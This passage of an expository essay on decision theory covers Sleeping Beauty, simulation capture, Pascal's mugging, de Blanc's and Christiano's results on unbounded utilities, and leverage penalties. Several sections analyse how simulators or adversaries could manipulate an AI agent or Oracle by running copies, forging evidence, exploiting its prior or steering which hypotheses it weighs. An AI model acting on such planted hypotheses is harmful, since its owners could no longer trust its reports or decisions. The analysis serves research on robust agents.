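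A thirder presses Right. Conitzer proves that a thirder who considers only the effects of the current press always gets the highest expected total if the payoffs from different wakings add up and no press affects a later waking. The proof does not show that thirders have the correct credence. Conitzer also describes a game that does not meet these conditions, in which Beauty earns more if she believes that an event with a 99% probability has a 1% probability. The mistake keeps her from following reasoning that would lead her to choose badly at every waking.

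*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has Beauty choose bets that maximise the growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion) instead of her expected payoff. She then makes the same bets when she wakes as she would have planned before going to sleep, and she never accepts a set of bets on which she is certain to lose.

An agent's betting odds depend on its credences, how often it will face the same choice, and how much the choice matters each time. In simulation capture, the agent faces the choice more often in simulations than in reality, but each simulated choice matters less.

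Matolcsi uses the same idea to answer a puzzle about nuclear war in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), the last post in the sequence. Some people argue that 80 years without a nuclear war is poor evidence that such wars are rare, because a war would have left fewer people alive to notice it. Matolcsi replies that civilisation would probably recover from a war and still eventually spread through space. Decisions in the depopulated worlds would then matter as much as decisions in the others, even with fewer people to make them. On this view, someone trying to influence the long-term future should treat the 80 years as good evidence that nuclear wars are rare.

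### What the simulators have to spend

Suppose that option a is better than option b by V in base reality. Simulators run M copies of the agent's situation, and in each copy b is better by v. The agent cannot tell which of the M + 1 situations it is in, so it gives each a credence of 1/(M + 1). Then:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (V − M × v) / (M + 1)

The agent's low credence in base reality appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of the difference but not its sign. The agent chooses a as long as V, its stake in base reality, is greater than M × v, the total stake across all M simulated copies. To make the agent indifferent, the simulators must raise that total to V.

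For example, suppose the choice is worth 10¹² in base reality and 1 in each of a million copies. The agent's credence that it is in base reality is about one in a million. Base reality therefore contributes about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶ to the comparison, while the copies together contribute about 1. The simulators could match base reality's contribution by running a trillion copies with stakes of 1, or by raising the stakes in each of the million copies to a million. If the agent acted on the most probable hypothesis instead, two copies with almost nothing at stake would be enough to determine its choice.

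The agent may also doubt that anyone is running copies. If q is the probability that someone is, the expected number of copies for each real agent is q × M, and the break-even point becomes V = q × M × v. On Thomas's reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million copies is enough to make an agent almost certain that it is a copy. But if each copy has stakes of 1, the simulations contribute only 1,000 to the comparison, while base reality contributes 10¹².

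The stakes in the copies have to be real. Showing a copy of the Oracle a satisfied president only changes what it observes. To make b better by v for an agent that cares about people's lives, the simulators must produce something of that value, such as long and happy lives for the people in the simulation. They also cannot influence many real agents with only the simulations needed to influence one. If K real agents face the same choice and none can tell itself apart from the copies, M × v must reach K × V.

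The attack therefore takes a lot of resources but is still possible, and it can be worthwhile for the simulators if they and the agent value different things. Simulators might be able to create something the agent values highly while giving up little that they value themselves, and gain control of a galaxy in return, although Matolcsi would call an exchange that gives the agent so much a fair deal rather than manipulation.

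### Tomasik's estimate

The break-even condition does not show how much is at stake in simulations. Tomasik estimates this for an altruist choosing between helping beings alive now and trying to improve the far future. In this calculation, simulators run simulations of planets like ours for science or for their own sake, not to manipulate anyone.

Tomasik uses "future fanaticism" to mean the view that the far future matters so much that the short-term effects of our actions are negligible. The argument for it is that computers could one day support vastly more conscious experience than Earth does now. But most simulations of our period probably end before the far future begins, because many short simulations take no more computing power than a single long one. If we are in a short simulation, we can still help beings alive now, but work aimed at the far future achieves nothing.

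The calculation measures experience in years of typical human life, adjusted for the complexity of the mind having the experience.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | Experience on Earth over the next century or two | E/N is perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
| N | Average experience that a civilisation about to colonise space will later create on its computers | As above |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience than a unit of present experience | 10⁴ |
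| D | Discount because the far future is harder to influence | 10⁻³ |
| F | Share of far-future experience in detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space | 10⁻⁶ |

Work aimed at the far future has an expected value of N × T × D on a real planet and nothing in a short simulation. Short-term help is worth E on each planet, real or simulated. Civilisations devote N × F of their computed experience to simulating such planets, which is enough for N × F / E simulated planets for each real one. Short-term help is therefore worth E on the real planet and N × F across the simulations. If L is the value of the far-future work and S the value of the short-term help:

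L/S = (N × T × D) / (E + N × F) = (T × D) / (E/N + F)

If nobody ran such simulations, F would be zero and, with E/N at 10⁻³⁰, work on the far future would be 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term help. With F at 10⁻⁶, it is still about 10⁷ times as valuable, but simulations have reduced its advantage by a factor of 10²⁴. A larger future would not restore the advantage, because a civilisation with more computers would also run more simulations. However large N becomes, L/S cannot exceed T × D / F.

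Tomasik offers the estimates as rough guesses. The discount D combines two factors. An altruist might have a 75% chance of making things better rather than worse in the short term but only a 53% chance in the far future, which cuts the expected benefit to about a tenth. Later generations might also undo the work, so Tomasik cuts it by a further factor of a hundred. T would be 10⁴ if one part in 10,000 of future experience were 10⁸ times as intense as ordinary experience. For F, Tomasik assumes that one part in 10,000 of future experience is in simulations of the past and that 1% of those simulations cover our period. Tomasik says the share of computing devoted to such simulations could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵.

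The result depends more on T and D than on F. Even an enormous future has modest stakes if the agent can barely influence it. With Tomasik's values, T × D is 10, so the far future wins even if F is 1. But he thinks T could be close to 1 if civilisations mostly run simulations for scientific purposes, and short-term help would then win if F exceeded about one in a thousand.

Tomasik's argument does not require confidence that we are in a simulation. Even if there is only a 1% chance that F is anywhere near its estimated value, the ratio rises to roughly 10⁹, still far below 10³¹. Another defence of focusing on the far future, which resembles the Reverse Pascal's Wager, is that we might be in base reality and can have an astronomical impact only there, so we should consider only that case. Tomasik answers that if all copies of a person choose alike, short-term help can also have an astronomical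 impact, because it happens in every simulation.

Tomasik expects short simulations to be more common than long ones, as short processes are on present-day computers, but grants that long simulations could weaken the argument because people in them would have a far future to influence. A civilisation with unlimited computing power might run whole universes from beginning to end. The civilisations inside would probably run simulations of their own, so most copies of us would still be in short ones. Tomasik gives little weight to the idea that simulated people could have a large impact by teaching their simulators something, because each simulation might be like one response in a survey of 5,000 people.

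Tomasik is most worried by the objection that the number of copies may depend on what the copies do. Suppose an altruist reduces wild-animal suffering by shrinking animal populations by 10%. If simulators have a fixed budget and spend most of it on simulating animals, they might use the savings to run about 10% more simulations, which would cancel most of the benefit. The break-even condition has a similar weakness, because it treats M as fixed.

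### Counting the same stakes twice

An agent can get this comparison wrong if it uses stakes to adjust its credences and then multiplies by the stakes again. Suppose one hypothesis has a credence of 0.999 and stakes of 1, and favours option a. A planted hypothesis has a credence of 0.001 and stakes of 100, and favours option b. The products are 0.999 and 0.1, so the agent should choose a. As shares of their total, the products are about 91% and 9%. If the agent mistakes these shares for credences and multiplies by the stakes again, it gets about 0.9 for a and 9 for b, and chooses b because it has weighted each hypothesis by the square of its stakes.

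Conitzer gives an example of this kind of error with Sleeping Beauty. Left now pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right still pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. Always pressing Left earns 2.5 on average, and always pressing Right earns 2. Suppose Beauty is a thirder who reasons that whatever she presses now, she will press at any other waking. She values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.7, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or about 2.7. She presses Right because she counts the two wakings after tails once in her credence and again in her payoff.

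In the example with a million copies, an agent could make the same mistake by multiplying a copy's stakes by a million because all the copies will choose alike. The copies' contribution would rise from 1 to a million, the same as base reality's. But the number of copies had already raised the agent's credence that it was in a simulation to near certainty. The agent can avoid this error by counting the copies in its credence and considering only what its own choice does in each situation, or by leaving them out of its credence and adding up what all of them do. Tomasik does the calculation both ways and gets the same formula.

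It is easy to count stakes twice when people define probability by betting odds, because the odds may already include the stakes. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* avoids this error by not calling such numbers probabilities. Matolcsi estimates that about one part in 10,000 of the influence his choices have on what he values comes from worlds where an existing religion is true. This number already reflects how much is at stake in those worlds, so multiplying it by an infinite reward to revive Pascal's Wager would count the stakes again. The scheme also needs a separate limit on the value that each set of worlds can contribute, because counting the stakes only once does not set one.

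### Predictors and selfish agents

The Oracle cannot use stakes-weighting to defend itself, because its owners asked only for the probability that the president will approve. Suppose the Oracle's credence in base reality is one in a million, and war would lead to approval with a probability of 95% in base reality and 1% in the simulations. The Oracle reports about 1%. It would report about the same if the figure for base reality were only 5%, so the owners cannot tell from the report how likely approval is in base reality.

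The owners could ask what will happen if the Oracle is in base reality. A commenter on Matolcsi's 2024 post suggested building this condition into the Oracle's goal, so that it tries to give its makers accurate answers in base reality and is indifferent to its accuracy anywhere else. This would remove the simulations' influence if the makers could specify what counts as base reality. Matolcsi notes that giving the Oracle the same credence as its owners about being in a simulation would not be enough. The resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth would still be small compared with the future of a universe, so both the Oracle and its owners might conclude that they were probably in a simulation.

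Selfish agents gain little from stakes-weighting. If an agent cares only about its own experiences, an hour of pain is as bad in a simulation as in base reality, so V and v are equal. A single simulated copy then carries as much weight as base reality, and a million copies outweigh it by a million to one. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish agents and suspects that the ordinary idea of selfishness is incoherent once copies exist.

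Armstrong reaches a similar view by comparing two kinds of selfish Beauty. In this version of the problem, the researchers create one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If a selfish agent cares only about the person with its own body, it should pay up to 67p for the coupon. If it also cares about a psychologically identical person who might have existed in its place after heads, it should pay no more than 50p. A selfish agent therefore has to decide what counts as itself before it can work out its stakes.

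Simulations of a single person would increase the pressure on selfish agents. Tomasik points out that simulators could run about seven billion times as many simulations of one person as of the whole human population. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people who take this possibility seriously might have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in distant countries, since their retirement and those countries might not exist. Tomasik thinks the possibility should make people only slightly more selfish, because it may be hard to fake a person's friends and family without simulating them too, and few simulators would want huge numbers of copies of one particular person.

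### Whether a prior is still needed

Matolcsi wrote in 2024 that probabilities are "cursed" and only expected values are real. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that an agent needs credences to calculate expected values. It has to consider the worlds that might exist, decide how much weight to give each, and multiply that weight by its impact there. Ngo suggested that an agent should instead think of itself as being in many places at once, with no fact about which one it is really in. How much it cares about its effects in each place would depend on something like a negotiation between the different parts of its mind.

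Matolcsi replied that an agent can identify all the beings whose decisions correlate with its own, add up the effects of those decisions, and reasonably call the sum an expected utility. Ngo answered, "You still need a prior over worlds to calculate impacts." Matolcsi thought there might be an objective fact about how real each world is, which an ideal prior would reflect. Ngo thought choosing a prior was more like choosing ethical values, although logic and mathematics might make some priors much more natural than others.

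Ngo's point matters for manipulation because stakes-weighting does not protect the prior. In the break-even condition V = q × M × v, simulators can increase M by running more copies, but stakes-weighting requires them to put value v at stake in each one. The agent's estimate of q, however, comes from its prior and its evidence. An adversary can raise that estimate by forging evidence or exploiting a feature of the prior. Raising it from one in a million to one in ten makes the same simulations count for 100,000 times as much, without adding any value to them.

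By 2026, Matolcsi had moved closer to Ngo. The last post in the sequence treats the weight of each world as a measure of how much one cares about it, and lets people choose their weights as they choose their moral values. A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that this confuses caring with believing, since we expect the sun to rise because we find inductive reasoning convincing, not because we care more about worlds where it rises. If weights were values, an agent could dismiss a planted hypothesis by refusing to care about it. But it could dismiss a true, unwelcome hypothesis in the same way, so it would still need a standard for telling planted hypotheses from true ones.

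### Large simulations and engineered suffering

Matolcsi accepts that a civilisation in a huge universe could run enormous simulations or reward simulated people with resources outside them, so a choice in such a simulation could matter more than a choice in a small base reality. Matolcsi still thinks it reasonable to focus on base reality, because a universe that can contain a huge simulation is larger still, and important choices in its base reality matter even more. Tomasik supports this by arguing that a civilisation with the computing capacity for N units of experience cannot simulate futures containing more than N, and would probably devote only around a hundredth of its capacity to such simulations.

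This limit compares all simulations with all real futures, so it does not protect every individual agent. Suppose a civilisation controls resources worth 10²⁰ by the agent's standards, and the agent's choice in base reality is worth 10¹². The civilisation could match the agent's stakes using one part in 100 million of its resources. The agent could appeal to the importance of base reality in the civilisation's universe only if someone there faced the same choice.

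Simulators may also need less computing if they can produce very intense experiences. Tomasik's estimate of T allows for experiences 10⁸ times as intense as ordinary ones. If simulators threatened the people in each copy with suffering that raised the copy's stakes from 1 to 10⁸, they could match a real choice with stakes of 10¹² using 10,000 copies instead of a trillion. The agent also need not be sure that the copies exist. If it thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone was running 10 million of them, their expected stakes would again be 10¹². Stakes-weighting would then work in the simulators' favour, because the agent would be weighing an improbable hypothesis with very large stakes.

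## When claimed stakes grow faster than credence falls

An adversary can exploit an agent's concern for improbable, high-stakes hypotheses without running any simulations. The commenter on Matolcsi's 2024 post who warned of endless muggings thought a few words would be enough. A stranger offers the agent infinite resources outside the simulation in return for $5, and threatens to torture infinitely many copies of everyone on Earth if it refuses. If the agent distrusts infinities, the stranger names an enormous finite number. If the agent does not mind losing $5, the stranger can demand something worse, and can keep coming back with new demands.

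The commenter inferred that natural selection would never produce agents that give in to this, and that companies would train the habit out of AI systems long before those systems became very capable. This may explain why strangers cannot collect $5 from real people in this way, but it leaves open what rule people follow instead and whether that rule is good. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry in 2007. A person laughs the mugger off, but a machine built to calculate probabilities and multiply them by utilities will act on the answer, however absurd it looks to us.

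### The condition for a successful mugging

Suppose an attacker claims that complying will gain the agent n utils, or save it from losing them, and that complying costs c. Let p(n) be the agent's credence in this claim, minus its credence that complying would have the opposite effect. An agent that maximises expected utility complies if

p(n) × n > c

The attacker chooses n, so the attack succeeds if the inequality holds for at least one n. Whether such an n exists depends on how quickly the agent's credence falls as the claimed payoff grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern, distinguishes three cases, in which credence falls faster than the payoff grows, at the same rate, or more slowly. The table gives p(n) × n for four agents that each assign a credence of 0.001 to a promise of one util.

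| How credence falls | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1/n² | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Like 1/n | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Like 1/√n | 0.03 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Consider an agent whose wallet is worth one util and an attacker who promises n utils in exchange for it. If the agent's credence in the promise falls like 1/n², larger promises give it less reason to hand over the wallet. If credence falls like 1/n, the expected gain is 0.001 utils whatever the size of the promise, so the agent always refuses. If credence falls like 1/√n, it falls too slowly, and the agent hands over the wallet for any promise above a million utils. In Bostrom's dialogue, the victim's credence does not fall at all once the mugger claims magical powers.

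An attacker can also try to get around a falling credence by splitting the demand. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once. Each promise is smaller and so more credible, and an agent whose credence falls faster than 1/n might accept them all after rejecting the single large deal. The essay recommends 1/n because it would treat both deals alike, but a 1/n agent can also accept the small deals after rejecting the large one. The 1/n agent in the table refuses to give one util for a promise of 1,000. If the attacker instead asks for 0.0005 utils at a time and promises half a util in return, the agent's credence in each promise is 0.002. It expects to gain 0.001 utils for every 0.0005 it gives up, so it accepts, and after 2,000 rounds it has lost the whole util. Only a constant credence treats the two deals alike, and that is the easiest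 to exploit. An agent with a falling credence has to notice that the small requests form a series and judge them as a single promise.

Experience gives an agent only limited help. The agent can lower its credence in the mugger's claims when it catches the mugger breaking a promise, but it will never find out what happened to people in an outer world.

### Why short descriptions help the mugger

For most numbers, a simplicity prior lowers an agent's credence roughly as fast as the claimed stakes grow, because larger claims are more complicated and the prior penalises complexity. Specifying an arbitrary number n with 40 binary digits takes about 40 bits, and a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives n a weight of about 2⁻⁴⁰, which is close to 1/n.

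The mugger, however, can pick a huge number that is simple to describe. Yudkowsky notes that writing out 3↑↑↑3 (a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion layers) in full would take far more material than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. To keep p(n) × n from growing, the agent's credence would have to halve for each of the number's binary digits. But a program of a few lines can compute the number. Even if we allow 1,000 bits for that program, a simplicity prior lowers the credence by a factor of only about 10³⁰¹, which makes no practical difference to a number like 3↑↑↑3. Adding a fourth arrow takes at most a few more bits and produces a number so large that 3↑↑↑3 is negligible by comparison. A simplicity prior therefore falls too slowly, because the mugger can choose from the exceptional large numbers that have short programs.

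Apart from the number itself, the mugger's story does not get much more complicated as the promised amount grows. The philosopher Peter Baumann answered Bostrom by arguing that Pascal's credence should fall as the amount rises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies that the mugger would use the same mechanism to deliver any amount. An ordinary man needs more money to deliver 20,000 livres than to deliver 100, so his larger promise is less credible. A man who can do magic needs nothing extra to deliver more, so the credibility of the mugger's promise depends on whether he can do magic.

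Pascal can consistently give the same credence to the mugger keeping any promise, however large, though doing so may be unwise. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this is incoherent, because infinitely many integers cannot each have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. That is correct if the integers are rival answers to one question, such as how much the mugger will pay tomorrow. But "he would pay 10 if he promised 10" and "he would pay 1,000 if he promised 1,000" can both be true, and a single hypothesis about his powers implies both.

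Yudkowsky considers a prior that also penalises hypotheses for the computation they need. Simulating n people takes at least n steps, so dividing a hypothesis's weight by its running time would reduce its credence by a factor of at least n. Yudkowsky calls this "a hack that solves the problem" and asks whether explanations that need more computation are really less likely. The same penalty would be a reason to suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation than real galaxies.

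### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that it goes beyond single offers. The setting in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, is deliberately simple. The environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent chooses an input, receives the output, and has a utility for each possible output. It has already tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc assumes that:

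- the agent gives a positive credence to every computable function that fits the data so far;
- these credences have a computable floor, meaning that a computer can take any program on the list and calculate a positive number that the agent's credence in it does not fall below;
- utility is unbounded, and a computer can find outputs whose utility is as large as one likes, in either direction.

The universal prior's weights of 2⁻ᴸ provide such a floor. The expected utility of choosing k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f. De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge, because infinitely many of its terms have an absolute value of at least 1.

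The proof relies on a function B that no computable function always exceeds. If all programs are numbered, B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for input k, ignoring those that never finish. If some computable function F were always larger than B, one could write a program that finds its own number m on the list and prints F(m). B(m) would then be at least F(m), which is a contradiction. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

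De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces the known data for every input the agent has tried. For a new input, it runs the program on k and returns an output whose utility is at least the resulting number. Because this construction is mechanical, a computer can calculate a lower bound on the agent's credence in each such hypothesis, and so an upper bound on 1/credence. That upper bound is a computable function, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility of at least 1/credence, so it contributes at least 1 to the sum.

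The same argument works for any threshold, not just 1. A computable function multiplied by 1,000 is still computable, for example, so infinitely many hypotheses each contribute more than 1,000. For any cost c, then, the agent's own prior already contains hypotheses whose credence times utility exceeds c.

These hypotheses return the same output for every untried input, so they have enormous utilities but no stakes in a choice between two such inputs. But a small change to each hypothesis gives it stakes, by making it return the valuable output only for k and some fixed, ordinary output for the other untried inputs. The changed hypotheses are still computable and still fit the data, so the same proof applies to the difference between choosing k and choosing something else.

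De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility that depends on its infinite sequence of perceptions. If that utility has no upper limit, and a computer can find sequences that exceed any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. More evidence does not help, because the environments that cause the problem predict everything the agent has seen so far, so updating never reduces their probability.

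De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, and compares this to supposing that people care about perceiving their friends and family and not about the friends and family themselves. An agent might escape the theorem if it cares about the world directly, depending on its utility function, or if its utility function is uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite, because any environment that produces high utility has a low prior. The agent could also refuse to consider some computable environments. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest choice.

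Later work on ideal agents has in effect taken that approach. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses an interactive version of the universal prior to maximise its total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI pursue other goals and proves that it has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function. Continuity here means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference. When the possible actions and perceptions at each step are finite in number, every continuous utility function is bounded, so the result does not conflict with de Blanc's. Suppose an agent values a history at the number of days before it first sees a red light, and at zero if it never sees one. This utility function is unbounded, and it is not continuous, because a history with no red light, worth zero, can match a history of enormous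 value for any number of days.

### Undefined choices without a mugger

If every policy has an undefined expected utility, as it does for the agent de Blanc describes, the rule "choose the action with the highest expected utility" gives no reason to pay the mugger, refuse or do anything else. This is a worse problem than losing money to a mugger, and it arises even without one, because the hypotheses are already in the agent's prior.

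A real agent can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected-value calculation always gives an answer. But the answer depends on which hypotheses it has included when it stops. One more hypothesis can outweigh all the earlier ones combined, and the next can reverse the result again. Someone who can draw the agent's attention to particular hypotheses, or choose the order in which it considers them, can influence its decision without changing any of its credences. The mugger does a crude version of this by mentioning one hypothesis and leaving out the others.

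The St Petersburg game, which dates from the eighteenth century, has the same structure. As *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) describes it, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every head, so the player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payout, and since there are infinitely many, the expected payout is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the utility of money is its logarithm, which makes the expected utility 2 × ln 2, the same as the utility of a guaranteed $4. But if the prizes grow so fast that their logarithms double each time, the expected utility is infinite again.

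In the St Petersburg game, a prize of $n has probability 1/n. A player would never pay more than $1 for a ticket that wins only one particular prize, yet should pay any price for the whole game. So an agent can be safe from every single offer and still have an infinite expected utility. Even credences that fall like 1/n² don't always prevent this. If there is one hypothesis with stakes n for every positive whole number n, and its credence is proportional to 1/n², the contributions to expected utility are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

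The game would be less useful to an adversary than the mugging. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post observed that someone who offers the game has to pay the winners and will soon run out of money. If the house has $1.1 trillion (about 2⁴⁰ dollars), the game is worth only about $41. The mugger's promise has no such limit because he never has to show that he can keep it.

Infinite payoffs make the inequality trivial. If n is infinite, p(n) × n is infinite for any positive credence, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven has the same expected utility as a certainty of it. This protects the agent in an odd way, because keeping the wallet also has some tiny chance of leading to heaven. Paying and refusing therefore tie, as in the rival-gods reply to Pascal's Wager.

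In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) removes these ties by using the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite numbers of many sizes. If ω stands for 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the St Petersburg game is worth ω, half a chance of playing it is worth ω/2, and a version with doubled prizes is worth 2ω. Ord argues that this undermines a common reason for insisting on bounded utility, that infinite expectations can't be compared. But using the hyperreals does not weaken the stakes attack. For a finite n, p(n) × n is unchanged, and a mugger who offers a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the St Petersburg game is now offering an expected value of ω/10¹⁵, which is more than any finite amount.

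### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that the conflict arises even for an agent that has no utility function, only preferences between lotteries. Replacing expected utility with another way of ranking gambles therefore does not by itself remove the conflict. The argument starts with three conditions. The agent never prefers A to B and B to A at the same time. There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. And if one lottery improves on every possible result of another, the agent prefers the improved lottery, a principle called dominance.

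Suppose a lottery has prizes 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Replacing each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up is an improvement, because the next prize is more than twice as good. For example, a player who would have won 1 gets an even chance of 3. By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the new chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the list. The two lotteries are therefore identical, which means the agent prefers a lottery to itself.

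Using hyperreals does not avoid this contradiction. Each prize has the same probability in both lotteries, so any method that values a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities must value the two equally and therefore violate dominance.

An agent can avoid the contradiction by treating all infinitely good lotteries as impossible to compare, but it would then see no benefit in an extra dollar in every possible world, or in doubling the probability of every good outcome. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, and thinks matters are worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a player wins 2 with probability 1/2, loses 8 with probability 1/4, wins 24 with probability 1/8, loses 64 with probability 1/16, and so on. The expected value is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + 5 − .... One can group the terms as (1 − 2) + (3 − 4) + ..., where every group is a bad bet, or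 as 1 + (−2 + 3) + (−4 + 5) + ..., where every group is a good one. If a mixture of bad bets is bad and a mixture of good bets is good, the game is both better and worse than not playing.

Ord discusses this same series, whose hyperreal value has a magnitude of about half of ω. He calls its sign indeterminate because it depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. For an agent facing both extravagant threats and extravagant promises, this is a formal version of the problem with adding hypotheses in a particular order.

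Christiano thinks it is easiest to give up unbounded utilities, but grants that people may have them. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for such people is to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and build some other theory of choice. Commenters proposed allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that this leaves much of the original idea, since a person who considers only finitely many outcomes has a best one among them. Christiano also argues that parents deciding how to raise a child already face infinitely many possible outcomes, because the child might one day face any of infinitely many decisions.

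### Credences that fall fast enough

Another reply keeps both unbounded utility and probability, and holds that the agent's credences are at fault. One commenter on Christiano's post was comfortable with unbounded utilities "as long as extremely good/bad events are also sufficiently unlikely". An agent can meet this condition with a prior in which credence falls fast enough as the stakes rise, and which gives no credence to infinite stakes. Such an agent refuses the mugger, and its expected utility sums converge. Critics call this reply dogmatic, because the agent is extremely confident that the mugger is lying, and its main reason seems to be that it dislikes the consequences of being less confident.

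Defenders of a prior against enormous stakes can answer that all learning from experience depends on some assumption that experience cannot justify. After 99 heads in a row, an agent that considers every sequence of tosses equally likely must give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. An agent can expect another head only if it favoured regular sequences from the start. If we accept a preference for simple hypotheses because we could not act sensibly without it, we might accept a prior against enormous stakes for the same reason. This defence is respectable, and it describes how most people react to the mugger. Yudkowsky says he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

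Unlike a preference for simplicity, a prior that penalises high stakes depends on what the agent cares about, and this is where the analogy between them is weakest. Two physicists with the same evidence could disagree about whether the universe contains 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants because only one of them cares about distant strangers.

The required credences are also extraordinarily low. De Blanc's theorem applies to any prior with a computable floor, so a prior that avoids it must give some computable hypotheses less credence than any computable floor. The same commenter who defended unbounded utilities thought that bounded functions are the only computable utility functions with finite expectations under the universal prior. That prior gives a reasonable probability to a program that picks a target utility at random, as in a St Petersburg game, and then searches for an outcome that reaches it. The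 dogmatic agent must treat this short program as far less likely than its length suggests.

Even a lifetime of evidence could not overcome a credence this low. Suppose a person takes in 10²⁰ bits of information over a lifetime, which is a generous estimate. If all these experiences were random noise, any particular lifetime of them would have a probability of 2 to the power of −10²⁰. Evidence can therefore improve the odds of the mugger's story against random noise by at most a factor of 2 to the power of 10²⁰, which is far smaller than 3↑↑↑3. If the agent starts with a credence of 1/3↑↑↑3 in the story, the mugger could open a door in the sky and spend decades showing it the people he had threatened, and the agent would still conclude that its senses were producing noise.

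Another commenter suggested a more modest version based on physics, which multiplies the maximum density of data by the volume of space and time we can affect before the universe runs down. The result is finite, so there would be only finitely many possible outcomes and neither de Blanc's nor Christiano's argument would apply. But this works only if the agent is certain of the physics, because any positive credence that the universe is infinite, or that the limit is wrong, restores the large hypotheses. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* asks whether a theory of rationality should depend on what cosmologists currently believe.

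Christiano doubts that our actual credences fall fast enough, writing in the discussion under the post that a realistic distribution over possible worlds seems to diverge in the same way as the St Petersburg game, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. Scepticism about one's own importance would not be enough to prevent this. If one person's decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 others, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all make the same decision about lunch. None would have unusual influence, but the total at stake in their choice would be just as large.

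## Lowering the credence of having great influence

A prior against enormous stakes looks arbitrary if it depends on what the agent happens to care about. Hanson suggested a prior that depends instead on the agent's position among other people. The agent may believe in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants if the evidence supports this, but it should doubt that it is the one inhabitant whose choice determines what happens to all the others. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It multiplies the agent's credence that it can affect n others by a factor proportional to 1/n.

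### One decider among n people

LessWrong's entry *Pascal's Mugging* gives the basic reason for lowering this credence. If one person can decide whether 3↑↑↑↑3 others exist, and those others have no similar power, then only about one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can be the decider. An agent that does not yet know which person it is should therefore start with a credence of about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 that it is the decider.

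In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky extends the argument to shared responsibility. Suppose that at most 10 decisions can greatly affect any one person's life, and that at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision. Then at most 100 people decide any one person's fate, so a population of N contains at most 100 × N pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Anyone who decides the fate of X people is the decider in X of these pairs, so at most 100 × N/X people can do so. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them. The same argument applies to events in a finite network of causes.

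This argument doesn't mention values, so two physicists who care about different things get the same answer. It also changes what a mugger has to do. Let q be the agent's credence in the mugger's story before it applies the penalty or sees any evidence. Let R be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the story is true than if it is false. As long as the resulting credence is small:

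credence × stakes ≈ (q × R / n) × n = q × R

The number of lives cancels out. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and can increase his influence only with better evidence.

The penalty is not enough on its own, however. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that gives a credence of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to the mugger's promise to save 3↑↑↑3 people for $5, so the expected gain is one life. The agent then offers a penny for a 500th as many lives. Its credence in this smaller promise is 500 times higher, so it expects to save one life for a penny. There is also a separate hypothesis for every possible number of lives, and each contributes one expected life, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the usual penalty for complexity as well. If q is 2⁻ᴸ for a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe, the contributions add up to a finite total.

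### Pascal's Muggle

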